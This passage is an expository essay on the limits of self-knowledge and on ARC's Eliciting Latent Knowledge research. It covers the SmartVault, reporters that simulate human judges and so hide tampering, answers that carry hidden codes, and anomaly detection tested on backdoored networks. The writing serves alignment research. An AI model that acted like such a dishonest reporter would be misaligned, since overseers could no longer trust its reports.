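David Wolpert, co-author of the scrambling test, takes a different approach in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). He thinks that a knower must be able to answer questions about what it knows. He objects that standard epistemic logic allows a rock on the moon to know whether it is in sunlight, because the rock's temperature depends on whether it is in sunlight.

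He considers the set $U$ of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device has a setup $X(u)$, which includes the question it faces in history $u$, and a conclusion $Y(u)$, which is 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". It must give each answer in at least one history. The device infers a quantity $\Gamma$ if, for every possible value $\gamma$ of that quantity, there is a setup $x$ such that in every history with that setup

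$$Y(u) = 1 \text{ exactly when } \Gamma(u) = \gamma$$

For example, a device infers whether the sky will be cloudy at noon if one setup always correctly answers "Will it be cloudy?" and another always correctly answers "Will it be clear?" Since the definition doesn't mention time, it covers observation and memory as well as prediction.

Wolpert then proves that no device can infer everything. If $\Gamma$ is the device's own conclusion $Y$, inferring it would require a setup in which $Y$ is "yes" exactly when $Y$ is "no", which is impossible.

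He applies this to an intellect imagined by Pierre-Simon Laplace, which knows every force and position in nature and can therefore foresee the whole future. Suppose we ask the intellect a question at ten o'clock and it answers at eleven. We take all the states of the universe at eleven in which it is answering "yes" and use the laws of physics to work out what each becomes by noon. Our question is whether the universe at noon will be in none of these later states. In a deterministic universe, the correct answer to this question about noon is "yes" exactly when the intellect says "no" at eleven.

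More computing power wouldn't help, nor would writing the correct answer into the intellect's program. A team of intellects, with an overseer to decide which one answers, wouldn't help either, because the team and its overseer together are just another device.

A second device may be able to answer the question that the first one can't. But if any setup of one device can occur together with any setup of the other, they can't both infer each other. Suppose we ask one device, Bob, whether the other, Alice, is answering "yes", and at the same time ask Alice whether Bob is answering "no". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so one of them must be wrong.

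These limits apply to guaranteed correctness, which requires the device to be right in every history with the relevant setup. They don't make any particular thing unknowable. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves that for any one quantity there is some device that infers it. This offers limited reassurance, because a device in his sense is only a pair of functions, there may be nobody who knows how to build it, and his definition counts even accidentally correct answers as inference.

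### "Will your answer to this question be no?"

Suppose a machine can print only "yes" or "no". The table shows what happens when we ask it about its own answer and when we ask it whether a diamond is in a vault.

| Question | If it prints "yes" | If it prints "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Will your answer to this question be no? | Wrong | Wrong |
| Will your answer to this question be yes? | Right | Right |
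| Is the diamond in the vault? (It is.) | Right | Wrong |
| Is the diamond in the vault? (It isn't.) | Wrong | Right |

Suppose a machine must print "yes" or "no" in reply to the question "Will your answer be 'no'?" If it prints "yes", the answer is false because it did not print "no". If it prints "no", the answer is also false because it did print "no". The machine therefore cannot answer correctly, however much it knows about itself.

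But self-reference alone doesn't cause the trouble, because a machine asked whether its answer will be "yes" is right whether it says "yes" or "no". Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, follows a general method for deriving such limits. The method requires a function that turns every option into a different one, such as swapping "yes" and "no", or actions $a$ and $b$.

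Letting the machine announce probabilities can make a correct forecast possible. Suppose a contrary machine announces a probability $q$ that it will push the red button, and then pushes it with probability $1-q$. If it announces 90%, it will push the button only 10% of the time, but a forecast of 50% is correct.

Ismael explains in *The Open Universe* why it is hard to maintain that the original question has no true answer, and that the machine therefore hasn't failed at anything, when the answer is a physical event. Once the word "no" appears on a screen, a camera may record it and a person in the room may tell others about it. If we refuse to say whether the word appeared, we must also refuse to say whether these other events happened.

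It would be better for the machine to print "?". It then outputs nothing false, and anyone watching can see that it didn't answer "no". The machine can report this too, but only afterwards, in reply to a separate question.

The diamond causes no such problem, because the word the machine prints doesn't affect whether the diamond is in the vault. One of the two answers is therefore correct, and these theorems don't rule out building a machine that gives it. The same is true for a number in the machine's memory, or for whether a certain activation was above zero when a language model read the third word of a prompt. That activation's value is already fixed when the model answers, so the answer doesn't change it. Experiments are needed to find out whether actual models can report such things.

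The deciding factor is whether the correct answer depends on the machine's own answer. Suppose the machine also guards the vault. It removes the diamond if it has just said the diamond will be there tonight, and leaves it in place if it has said "no". Either answer will be wrong, so the question about tonight has become a version of the question in the heading.

Asking about the past doesn't always avoid the problem either. In a deterministic universe, we could ask the machine whether an hour ago it was in one of the states that lead it to answer "no" to this question. The machine can't answer correctly, even though the question is about an earlier internal state. But someone would have to construct such a question on purpose, and it is nothing like asking what a particular activation was.

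Breuer's limit applies to ordinary self-report, meaning a machine's statements about its own knowledge or internal state. It rules out a complete account of the machine and its surroundings as they are at the moment of reporting, but people rarely need one. For example, someone who wants to know whether a model has noticed a theft needs the answer to one question, and the model can record that answer in a small part of its state.

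Questions about a machine's future behaviour are harder to classify. A language model reads its own earlier output as it continues a text, so if we ask whether it will refuse the next request, its forecast becomes part of the input it acts on. A model that tends to do what it has said it will do could make almost any forecast come true. If a model always did the opposite of what it forecast, it could never forecast correctly with a plain "yes" or "no", although an observer could still predict its behaviour by keeping the forecast private.

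## Training a reporter to say what a predictor knows

The theorems about self-knowledge don't rule out a machine that correctly answers whether a diamond is in a vault, but they don't show how to train one. If we reward a machine for answers that people judge to be correct, it may learn to say whatever people would believe. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this worry into a research problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. They want a training method that makes a model report its latent knowledge.

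### The SmartVault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a large array of sensors and moving parts. Nobody can operate all the parts by hand, so an AI system operates them. The system relies on a predictor, a model trained to predict observations. The predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the SmartVault carried out those actions. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then picks the actions whose predicted video gets the best rating from that model.

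This selects plans that look good on camera. One plan might trap a thief at the door, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a fake in its place. If the fake is good enough, both plans produce the same video and get the same rating, and the actions may be too complicated for anyone to tell from them which plan keeps the diamond safe.

We could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and his co-authors think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a more capable security system might find plans that fool the new cameras too. We would then have to keep adding sensors to check that the system was still protecting the diamond.

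However, the predictor seems to have the information we need. It could hardly predict what the camera will show after the theft without somehow representing the swap. So we add a reporter, a component trained to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. In practice, the reporter is a second output on the same network and shares the computation that infers what is happening. If the reporter answers "no" when we ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, we can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

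### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is with questions that people can answer confidently. We let a weak AI operate the SmartVault, so that people can follow everything it does and spot any tampering. People label the videos, and we train the reporter to match their labels. We then hope it will also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow. This could well work, since the predictor already represents the situation, and translating that representation may be the most natural way to answer.

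To show how it could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others and probabilities for each dependence. Inference means fixing some of the variables, such as what the camera shows, and working out how likely each value of the others is. The human's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad". The predictor's network might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point.

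The reporter must fill in the human's variables. A direct translator does this by converting the predictor's representation of the scene into human terms. It finds the points where the predictor places the diamond, checks whether they are inside the vault, and sets the human's variable to match. A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and works out what a human who saw them would conclude.

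The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens | What the video shows | Label in the training data | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief walks out with the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens, then takes the diamond | A hand, then a crooked photograph | No | No | No |
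| A thief leaves a perfect fake between two frames of video | The diamond | Not included | No | Yes |

The two reporters agree on every case in the training data, so they have the same loss, and the labels don't steer gradient descent towards either. They differ only in the last row, which the training data leaves out because a person watching the video would label it wrongly. If training produces the human simulator, the search procedure will again favour plans that fool people.

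### One wrong label

This tie depends on perfect labels. Suppose there are 10,000 training videos, and in one of them the tampering is too subtle for the labeller to notice. The diamond is gone, but the labeller writes "yes". The direct translator answers "no" and matches 9,999 labels, while the human simulator answers "yes", as a person watching the video would, and matches all 10,000. In a sense the simulator is the more accurate model, since the labels came from people watching videos.

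A labeler's slip of the finger would count against both reporters. Mistakes that follow from how people see and reason are the harmful ones, because the simulator reproduces them. If one label in every million had such a mistake, a billion labels would include 1,000 that favor the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the damage from bad labels. We could penalise an answer only when it is clearly worse than some alternative. We could train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and leave out any example that still seems doubtful. We could look for the few examples with an unusually large effect on the reporter and check them again. They expect bad labels to be easier to deal with than the tie, which would remain even if every label were right.

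### Better training data

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* presents its search for a solution as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker then describes a possible predictor, a possible human, and a bad reporter that training might produce instead of the direct translator. The builder can argue that this scenario is inconsistent or propose a new strategy. The scenario need not be likely, but the bad reporter must give a plainly wrong answer about something the predictor clearly knows. The players judge case by case whether a scenario meets this standard. The builder's strategy must require little more computation than training an ordinary predictor.

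In the builder's first improvement, a person operates the SmartVault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits flaw 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator labels the result "no", so a reporter that simulates the observer now gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

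But training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a much more thorough observer, one who checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter would match the operator's labels, but it would still fail if the SmartVault later used a flaw no human could think of, such as a way of corrupting the camera's memory through a transistor effect that human physics doesn't cover.

The next strategy uses AI assistants to help people understand more, so that they can operate the SmartVault in ways they couldn't have thought of before and label the results. Researchers have proposed training such assistants by breaking hard tasks into parts that people can check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work well. In their counterexample, training a network to predict how a protein folds may take much less compute than training one that can also explain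 to people why it folds that way. With limited compute, even people with good assistants may understand less than the predictor does. The bad reporter then simulates these better-informed people, and fails on any plan that relies on something they never learned.

To avoid this gap, the builder could use imitative generalization, which searches directly for the change to people's model of the world that would best help them predict the videos. In the best case, this would give people the predictor's understanding and take about as many resources as training the predictor. But the best model for predicting videos might have no variable that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict what the camera will show, but it isn't clear how they would label whether the diamond is there.

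### Penalties on the reporter

Since better labels aren't enough in the worst case, the builder can also penalise features of the reporter itself. Write $L(r)$ for the share of training labels that reporter $r$ fails to match, and $C(r)$ for some cost, such as the length of its program. Training then looks for the reporter with the lowest value of

$$L(r) + \lambda\,C(r)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the cost matters. With perfect labels, $L$ is zero for both reporters and the cheaper one wins. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels contains human mistakes that the simulator reproduces, the direct translator wins only when

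$$\lambda\,(C_{\text{simulator}} - C_{\text{translator}}) > \varepsilon$$

If the simulator's penalty were enough larger than the translator's, we could therefore tolerate a few mistakes in the labels. But if the translator has the larger penalty, even perfect labels won't help.

A penalty on complexity favours the translator only if the translator is simpler than the simulator. The simulator must contain a whole human model of the world, which has a fixed size. The translator needs only a kind of dictionary, but this may grow with the predictor until it is larger than the human model. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life. Their predictor tracks individual cells, but their humans see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid, and think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a constant speed. To recognise an object, the translator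 needs its exact pattern of cells. Listing a pattern cell by cell takes 10,000 bits for a square 100 cells wide and a million bits for one 1,000 cells wide. The simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, which grow much more slowly.

A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. The translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, whereas the simulator has to work out what a human would conclude. But if the predictor's network has ten trillion variables, even looking up an answer may be slow. Simulating human inference could take less time, at least on the problems in the training data. We could add harder problems, but many would not help. For example, the predictor might be no more able than the human to decrypt a message, so the translator would have no inferences to reuse. Christiano and his co-authors don't rule out a clever set of problems that would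 make translation faster than simulation.

The builder could also penalise a reporter for relying on late steps in the predictor's computation. Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips. The breaker responds with a thief who first makes the camera permanently unreliable and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Before the predictor has computed whether the diamond is safe, a reporter can already determine that people will believe it is, so the dishonest answer is available earlier than the honest one.

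Training can also penalize inconsistent answers. For example, two plans might lead to nearly identical actions and videos, except that a small clue reveals tampering in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only where the clue appears looks suspicious. But a bad reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. Since those checks depend mostly on the human model, passing them might still be easier than translating if the predictor is big enough. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might give the translator a large advantage.

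### The prize entries

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. Most of the proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

One group of entries would reward a reporter for varying its answers more. Suppose the predictor produces 100 identical videos of a diamond, but in 30 cases a thief has taken it. The simulator gives the same answer every time, while the translator answers "no" in those 30 cases. Rewarding variation therefore seems to favour the translator.

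But a reporter can vary its answers without being honest. The predictor's internal state is a list of numbers that differs between the 100 cases, even though the videos are the same. The reporter can use it as a random seed, a starting value for generating numbers that look random. If a person watching the video would think there was a 30% chance of theft, the reporter uses the seed to answer "no" about 30 times in 100. On average, the diamond would be gone in only nine of those cases. When people are certain, as they are about the training examples, all the reporter's answers match the labels. Flint's definition in terms of abstraction layers had the same weakness, since a register full of random bits scored as well as one that recorded something.

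Other entries would reward useful answers. For example, another AI might have to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, which would be hard if the answers were scrambled. The reporter could get around this by hiding information in its choice of words. We could prevent that by requiring answers to be short and consistent. Even then, the reporter might send a code through its answers to questions that observation doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC gave prizes to entries of this kind because defeating them took an additional pessimistic assumption, that such a code takes little computation.

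Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal based on continuity. Imagine a series of thefts in which a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time and halving the time with each new theft. By the tenth theft, this takes about two thousandths of a second and happens between two frames. The simulator reports the first nine thefts but reports that the diamond is safe in the tenth, although the ninth and tenth are almost the same. We could penalise jumps like this. But the predictor might store what it knows as sentences, in which case adding the word "not" would barely change its state but would completely change what it represents, and an honest reporter's answer would have to jump too.

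Other prize-winning entries would train a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. A simple predictor might be easy to translate, and each later reporter would need only a small update. The Alignment Research Center connects this with an optimistic view common among machine learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because this takes less change than becoming dishonest. The counterexample is a predictor that starts using a completely new way of predicting the world alongside its old one. The reporter then needs a second way of translating, and adding a human simulator for the new part may be easier than learning to translate it.

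Another strategy has the predictor hand some of its work to a model of human reasoning. The hope is that the predictor would get the most useful work from this model by describing the situation accurately. But it might do better by describing an imaginary computer in the corner of the room, running a calculation whose result the predictor needs. The human model would then work through the calculation, and its picture of the room would have almost nothing to do with reality.

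### Whether ordinary training would produce a simulator

An obvious objection is that a bad reporter may exist without gradient descent being likely to find it. Most of the counterexamples to the penalties assume that simulating a human is simpler or faster than translating. But a real network might represent diamonds much as people do, in which case a short translation would be enough. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that optimists about the problem seem to expect either that ordinary training on easy questions will work or that we can manage with weaker systems until those systems help us find something better.

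They study the worst case anyway because a method that works on today's systems may fail soon after AI becomes better than people at important tasks, with little warning and little time to replace it. Testing strategies on paper is also much faster than building them. They argue that real predictors will probably do something similar to the simplified Bayes nets, along with other things, and that the added complexity is unlikely to make honesty easier to train.

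These are good reasons to look for a method with a guarantee, but they don't show how likely an ordinary reporter is to be a simulator, because the breaker can win with a one in a million scenario. In a later post, Christiano described some small test problems, including one with a robber, a pushable diamond and two cameras on a grid. He saw very little reason to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn there, and thought that simply training a model to tell the cases apart should work. Success on such problems would therefore be weak evidence about much larger predictors. Experiments on language models provide more direct evidence about the networks people build.

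In 2021, Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem can be solved at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### Looking for the normal reason

That later post, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), describes a different approach. We start with a set of videos in which the diamond appears safe because it really is safe, and look for an explanation of how the predictor's internal calculations produce those predictions. When a new plan also leads to a video in which the diamond appears safe, we check whether the same explanation applies. If it doesn't, we treat the plan as suspicious, without needing a reporter that can describe what went wrong.

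Suppose the predictor simulates physics in detail. The diamond normally looks the same from one frame to the next because light is reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between frames, the picture still doesn't change, but now because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom replica would be a different case, since the arrangement of atoms would persist only because someone rebuilt it.

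Christiano states the general problem with a function $f$ that gives a number for each input, for example how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Its average over the ordinary cases is $\mathbb{E}[f]$. Given a new input $x^*$, we want to know how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary in ordinary cases, and how much comes from something new. This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a model may process an ordinary input in an unusual way. He suggested testing methods on networks with a backdoor, meaning that someone has trained them to behave differently on certain special inputs. A good method should recognise when one of those inputs is causing the behaviour.

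One worry is that good plans can be unusual too. A reader of Christiano's post commented that in the typical important case, we want to do things for unusual reasons. For example, if the SmartVault found a new way to protect the diamond, the diamond might stay on camera for a reason that never came up in the training videos. An alarm that went off for every new reason would stop us from using the plans we wanted a powerful AI for.

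The approach also needs a definition of "explanation". Nobody expects to prove that a large network's calculations keep a diamond in place, so ARC turned to heuristic arguments, which give a best guess that can change when someone points out something they missed. These arguments often assume that quantities are independent unless there is a known reason for them to be related. In 2022, ARC spent about a third of its research on defining heuristic arguments and another third on using them to detect anomalies. The remaining problem was finding explanations for real networks, which Christiano thought might be impossible.

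### ARC's current view

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) job notice *Researcher (expression of interest)* still referred applicants to the 2021 report for ARC's overall agenda, which was to design training objectives that give AI systems an incentive to report their internal beliefs honestly. But ARC's day-to-day work had moved towards estimating how a network behaves without relying on samples of its behaviour.

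*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent post giving one Alignment Research Center researcher's own view, illustrates this with numbers below $2^{30}$. Suppose we want to know how many have an even number of prime factors, counting repeated factors, and we check 1,000 of them and find that 520 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52% for the whole range. A heuristic estimate starts from the assumption that each number has a 50% chance of having this property, independent of the others. Under that assumption, the 1,000 results are information about only those 1,000 numbers, so the estimate for the whole range stays at almost exactly 50%.

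This caution is needed because training has shaped the network to look good to us, and it may behave well on every example we check and badly elsewhere. ARC hopes to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from how the network works, even if none has appeared in testing, and then train the network to lower that estimate. It plans to watch the network throughout training and record new structure as it forms, because a finished network might be impossible to analyse. Cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything from its code except the program's output for each input.

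Anomaly detection has become optional in this plan. The same researcher writes that it could help to tell whether the world looks good because it is good or because someone hacked the cameras, which is the SmartVault problem on a larger scale. Nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner" while they study why models perform well.

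Christiano has since returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes ARC's plan as two bets. One is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding such explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training the networks, which he considers less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the researchers' work obsolete.

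He still expects explanations to help with the original problem. If we knew why a diamond normally appears on camera, we might be able to train a system on that cause and not just on the picture. But ARC has spent little time on this step recently, because he thinks finding the explanations at all will probably be the main obstacle.

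## Deciding whether the predictor knows, and in whose concepts

A reporter's wrong answer is dishonest only if the predictor knew better, so anyone who claims that a training method has produced a dishonest reporter has to show what the predictor knew. Christiano and colleagues, who posed the problem, admit in an appendix headed "What does 'knowledge' mean?" that they have no formal definition, and they list seven informal signs of knowledge instead.

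### Seven signs

Suppose a model gives one answer to a question when another answer is better. On their account, the following signs together strongly suggest that the model knew the better answer:

1. The question is plainly about something in the outside world, both in this case and in the training examples.
2. The two answers are very different. If they are estimates of a quantity, they differ by much more than the uncertainty about it.
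3. The thing in question has effects that people can observe and roughly understand.
4. The model understands how people talk about the thing. It would answer correctly wherever people can tell what the answer is, if that lowered its loss.
5. The thing matters to the model's task, so other outputs would have been best if the thing had been different.
6. Some feature of the model's computation reliably varies with the thing, and the model gets a lower loss because of this correlation.
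7. On this particular input, the model's output gets a much lower loss than it would have if the worse answer had been right, and the same feature is the reason.

Suppose the thief's fake diamond in the SmartVault reflects the lamp in a slightly different place than the real one would, and no person watching the video would notice. We ask the reporter whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, and it answers "yes". The question is about a physical object, "yes" and "no" are opposite answers, and people know roughly how diamonds look on camera. Suppose also that the predictor is good at predicting what people say about diamonds.

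The other three signs concern the predictor's own task. Suppose it gives 99% probability to the fake's reflection and 1% to the diamond's. If the penalty is $-\log_2 p$, its penalty is about 0.01 bits when the fake's reflection appears, and would have been about 6.6 bits if the diamond had still been there. The prediction was good because something in the predictor's activations varied with whether the diamond was there, so all seven signs are present.

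The table applies the last three signs to this predictor and to three of Flint's cases.

| System | What we ask about | What varies with it inside the system | Does this improve performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Whether the diamond is on the pedestal | Some of its activations | Yes, it predicts the right reflection |
| Computer case with an imprint | Where the object was | The pattern of tiny changes in the case | No, the case has no task |
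| Video recorder | Where the object was | The stored images | Yes, if the task is to store accurate images |
| Video recorder | How far the object moves each hour | The differences between stored positions | No, it copies images equally well whatever the distance |
| Map on the sunken ship | The shape of the coast | The lines on the map | Yes if the task is to draw the coast, no if it is to reach port |

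None of Flint's three systems understands human language, so none could show all seven signs. But the last three signs work well on these systems even without the others. Judged by mutual information alone, the computer's case had as much knowledge as the register. Flint's relocation test measured only performance and could not identify which feature of the system was responsible. The last three signs require a correlation that makes the system perform better, so they exclude the computer's case and distinguish what the recorder has stored from what it has never worked out. The map still depends on which task we choose. For a trained network, the loss the engineers wrote down is at least an obvious choice.

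### Which counterfactual

Suppose the fake is perfect, so the camera shows exactly what it would have shown if the diamond had stayed. The prediction then gets the same loss either way, and the seventh sign is missing from the case that motivated the problem.

We could get it back by imagining a different alternative, in which the diamond is still on the pedestal and the thief has put the fake there too. The camera would then show two stones, and the prediction would do badly. Christiano and colleagues refer only to "some kind of counterfactual" and don't say how to choose one. They also don't call the signs necessary, so the predictor may know about a perfect theft without showing all seven. The signs aren't quite sufficient either, because Christiano and colleagues can imagine a case that has all of them but in which the model intuitively didn't know.

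Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, faced the same choice in *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) when considering Nozick's sensitivity condition, under which you don't know something if you would still believe it even if it were false. Demski imagines a predictor that sees someone push the first domino in a chain and knows that nothing will interfere. The predictor surely knows that the last domino will fall, but it fails Nozick's condition, because if we reached in and held up the last domino, it would see the same push and still expect that domino to fall.

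Demski therefore replaces the imagined intervention with a conditional probability. Suppose someone pushes the first domino in 500 of 1,000 runs, the last domino falls in exactly those 500, and the predictor expects it to fall in the same 500. Among the 500 runs in which the last domino stays up, the predictor never expected it to fall, so the predictor passes. We can treat the sixth sign the same way, by checking over many videos whether a feature of the predictor varies with the diamond's location. This doesn't restore the seventh sign for a perfect fake, because the videos that show a diamond look the same whether or not it is real.

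### Whether clear cases are enough

Christiano and his co-authors think they can make progress without a definition. Every method they have considered fails in some case where the model obviously knows better, so there is no need to argue about borderline cases yet. They would count it as major progress if a method did so well that people could only debate whether the model "really" knew. They don't expect a formal definition of the problem until someone solves it.

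One of them conceded more in an online discussion with Demski. He wrote that the informal idea of knowledge definitely isn't well defined, that this is the main way the whole problem is ill-defined, and that he would love to fix it. He still thought that obvious cases were enough for now. He added that they aren't enough when someone argues that the problem is impossible, because those arguments often rely on cases where it isn't clear whether the model knows.

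This is a good defence of the breaker's half of the game, since one clear failure is enough to reject a method. But the builder needs an actual solution, which Demski argues may have to rely on a definition. That is plausible because a training objective has to assign a loss to every answer, including answers about borderline cases.

Suppose thieves take the diamond in 100 videos. In 90 of them the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, and in the other ten its activations only contain clues from which a good detective could work it out. If we penalise the reporter for missing any of the 100 thefts, it has to learn to infer thefts from clues as well as to translate what the predictor has already worked out. To penalise it only for missing the 90, we first need a definition of knowledge that separates them from the other ten.

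Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, show what a formal definition can add. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model, which is like a Bayes net except that its arrows stand for causes. In their main example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can't base the AI's reward on whether the sun was shining, but an honest AI still gives its best guess about it.

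Friedl and colleagues call a variable latent if it is hidden from the people asking the questions, whether or not the AI observes it directly. Neptune, for example, was hidden from the astronomers who had inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. An AI could similarly have an instrument that people lack. Or both could receive the same data, such as the laser measurements a drone uses to judge distances, but only the AI could make sense of them.

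Their theorem concerns agents that choose the best policy after any change in the probabilities that govern their environment. For example, if the wind gauge jams and always reads zero, such an agent estimates the wind from the other measurements instead. By the theorem, no training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct during training. A strategy that does not favour any of these agents over the others may produce one that simulates how people evaluate its answers.

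This proves the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator, which a collection of clear cases could not do. But the theorem shows only that strategies that ignore the agent's internals can't guarantee success. It doesn't cover penalties on how the reporter computes its answers, or show how often ordinary training would go wrong. The definition also assumes that the agent has a causal model. With a real network, someone would still have to find out which activations make up that model, if any do.

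### How much the predictor counts as knowing

Demski proposes a definition that makes fewer assumptions about the predictor. We imagine a probability distribution that covers both the predictor's entire computation and events in the world that people can understand. To find out what some pattern of activations means, we look up how probable each event is given that pattern:

$$P(\text{the diamond is gone} \mid \text{the predictor's computation})$$

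If the diamond is gone in 95% of the possible situations that would produce this computation, the translation is "95% likely to be gone". Demski calls this distribution over situations a third-person perspective because someone could use it to translate between observers with different sensors, much as "north" is easier to pass on than "left" when people face different ways.

He points out two serious difficulties. The distribution would have to include worlds that work quite differently from how people think they do, and assign probabilities to human-readable events in those worlds. Building it would therefore require much of the translation it was supposed to provide. The definition also brings back logical omniscience, since a predictor that knows only how some dominoes are set up would count as knowing how they will fall.

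In a later post, Demski sorted possible definitions into three levels by how much computation a reporter would need to satisfy them. This definition is at the highest level, because it counts everything that anyone could infer from the predictor's state. He doesn't think that makes it unsafe, since a reporter that tells us more than the predictor knows is no danger to us. But such a reporter may be impossible to build.

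The middle level, like usable information, counts only what somebody could extract with reasonable effort. Demski's example is a book that explains a very fast way to sort lists, which gives its owner practical knowledge of the method only if the text isn't encrypted. To make this precise, he considers programs that read a record of the predictor's computation and then either give the answer or report that they can't tell. If a program is $K$ bits long and runs for $T$ steps, the predictor has the knowledge when

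$$K + \log T < L$$

for some chosen limit $L$.

Demski offers this as a first attempt. It gives no credit to a program that is right 95% of the time, but it accepts one that recognises a single situation and has the answer to it written in. The logarithm may also penalise long running times too little. In base 2, a 5,000-bit program that runs for about a million steps scores about 5,020. Trying every possible 128-bit key would multiply the running time by up to $2^{128}$, which is far beyond any real computer, but would add only about 128 to the score, so the encrypted book would count as almost as accessible as the readable one.

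At the least demanding level, the predictor must also know that it knows. Demski imagines a person who believes that water consists of tiny demons but makes all the predictions a chemist would make. A slightly different version of this person could answer in terms of hydrogen and oxygen, but the person doesn't know that. He suggests that deception requires this level of knowledge, since nobody can deliberately hide a true answer without knowing that they could have given it. If so, we might be able to prevent deception without extracting everything a predictor knows. He had not formalized this level.

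In the same discussion, the original report's co-author said that, in his own informal sense, a model knows something when it behaves differently depending on it to get a lower loss. He said this requires more than the middle level because the model must use the information, though it need not be aware of doing so.

*Inaccessible information* (Christiano) gives the example of a model trained to predict what Alice will say next. We can check its predictions by listening to her. The model may rely on a detailed representation of her thoughts and still be unable to answer "What is Alice thinking?" We could then learn about those thoughts only indirectly, by asking the model what she would say under various conditions.

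Suppose she is secretly planning to resign. We might ask the model what she would say to a close friend who promised not to tell anyone. But if she would lie to everybody, the model would correctly predict a lie every time, and no prediction of her words would state the plan. The model would still be using what it has inferred about her, because it needs that to predict when she will change the subject.

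### When the predictor has different concepts

The example assumes that the model represents Alice's plans and worries as such. The model might instead predict her words from quantities that psychologists have no names for. An ontology is the set of concepts that a person or model uses to describe the world. A mismatch between ontologies is a problem even for a reporter that tries to be honest.

Christiano and colleagues describe several kinds of mismatch between an AI's concepts and ours. The AI might represent the world as atoms, while people think in terms of solid objects. It might also use higher-level concepts than ours, such as forecasting the course of a society from principles about how ideas spread, without modelling what any individual wants. They are most worried about messier cases, in which parts of a network's computation don't match any concept people would recognise. At the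 time, they could not say whether finding the right translation was 50% of the problem's remaining difficulty or only 5%.

They have no general account of what makes a translation correct, or even of why a correct one should exist. Their intuition is that both models predict well because both correspond to reality in some way. A translation would go from the predictor's variables to reality, and from there to the human's variables. But this relies on the relation between a model and the world that Flint could not define.

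"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" avoids part of the difficulty by aiming only for narrow elicitation. The reporter has to answer only questions that people already understand, and only when the right answer would be clear to someone who knew what was going on, so it doesn't have to teach people new concepts. The report argues that this may be enough for safety, because if AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can settle the harder questions later.

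Suppose the predictor represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" There may be nothing in the predictor's ontology that stays the same over that minute. The reporter should still answer "yes", because the person's idea that it is the same chair explains why it looks almost identical to how it looked a minute ago.

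Now suppose somebody took the chair away at 7:05 and put an identical one in its place. It would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The same is true if somebody replaced it one tiny piece at a time. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether the ship of Theseus was still the same ship after all its planks had been replaced. The reporter doesn't have to settle that kind of question, only to distinguish an undisturbed chair from one that looks the same because someone chose the new parts to match.

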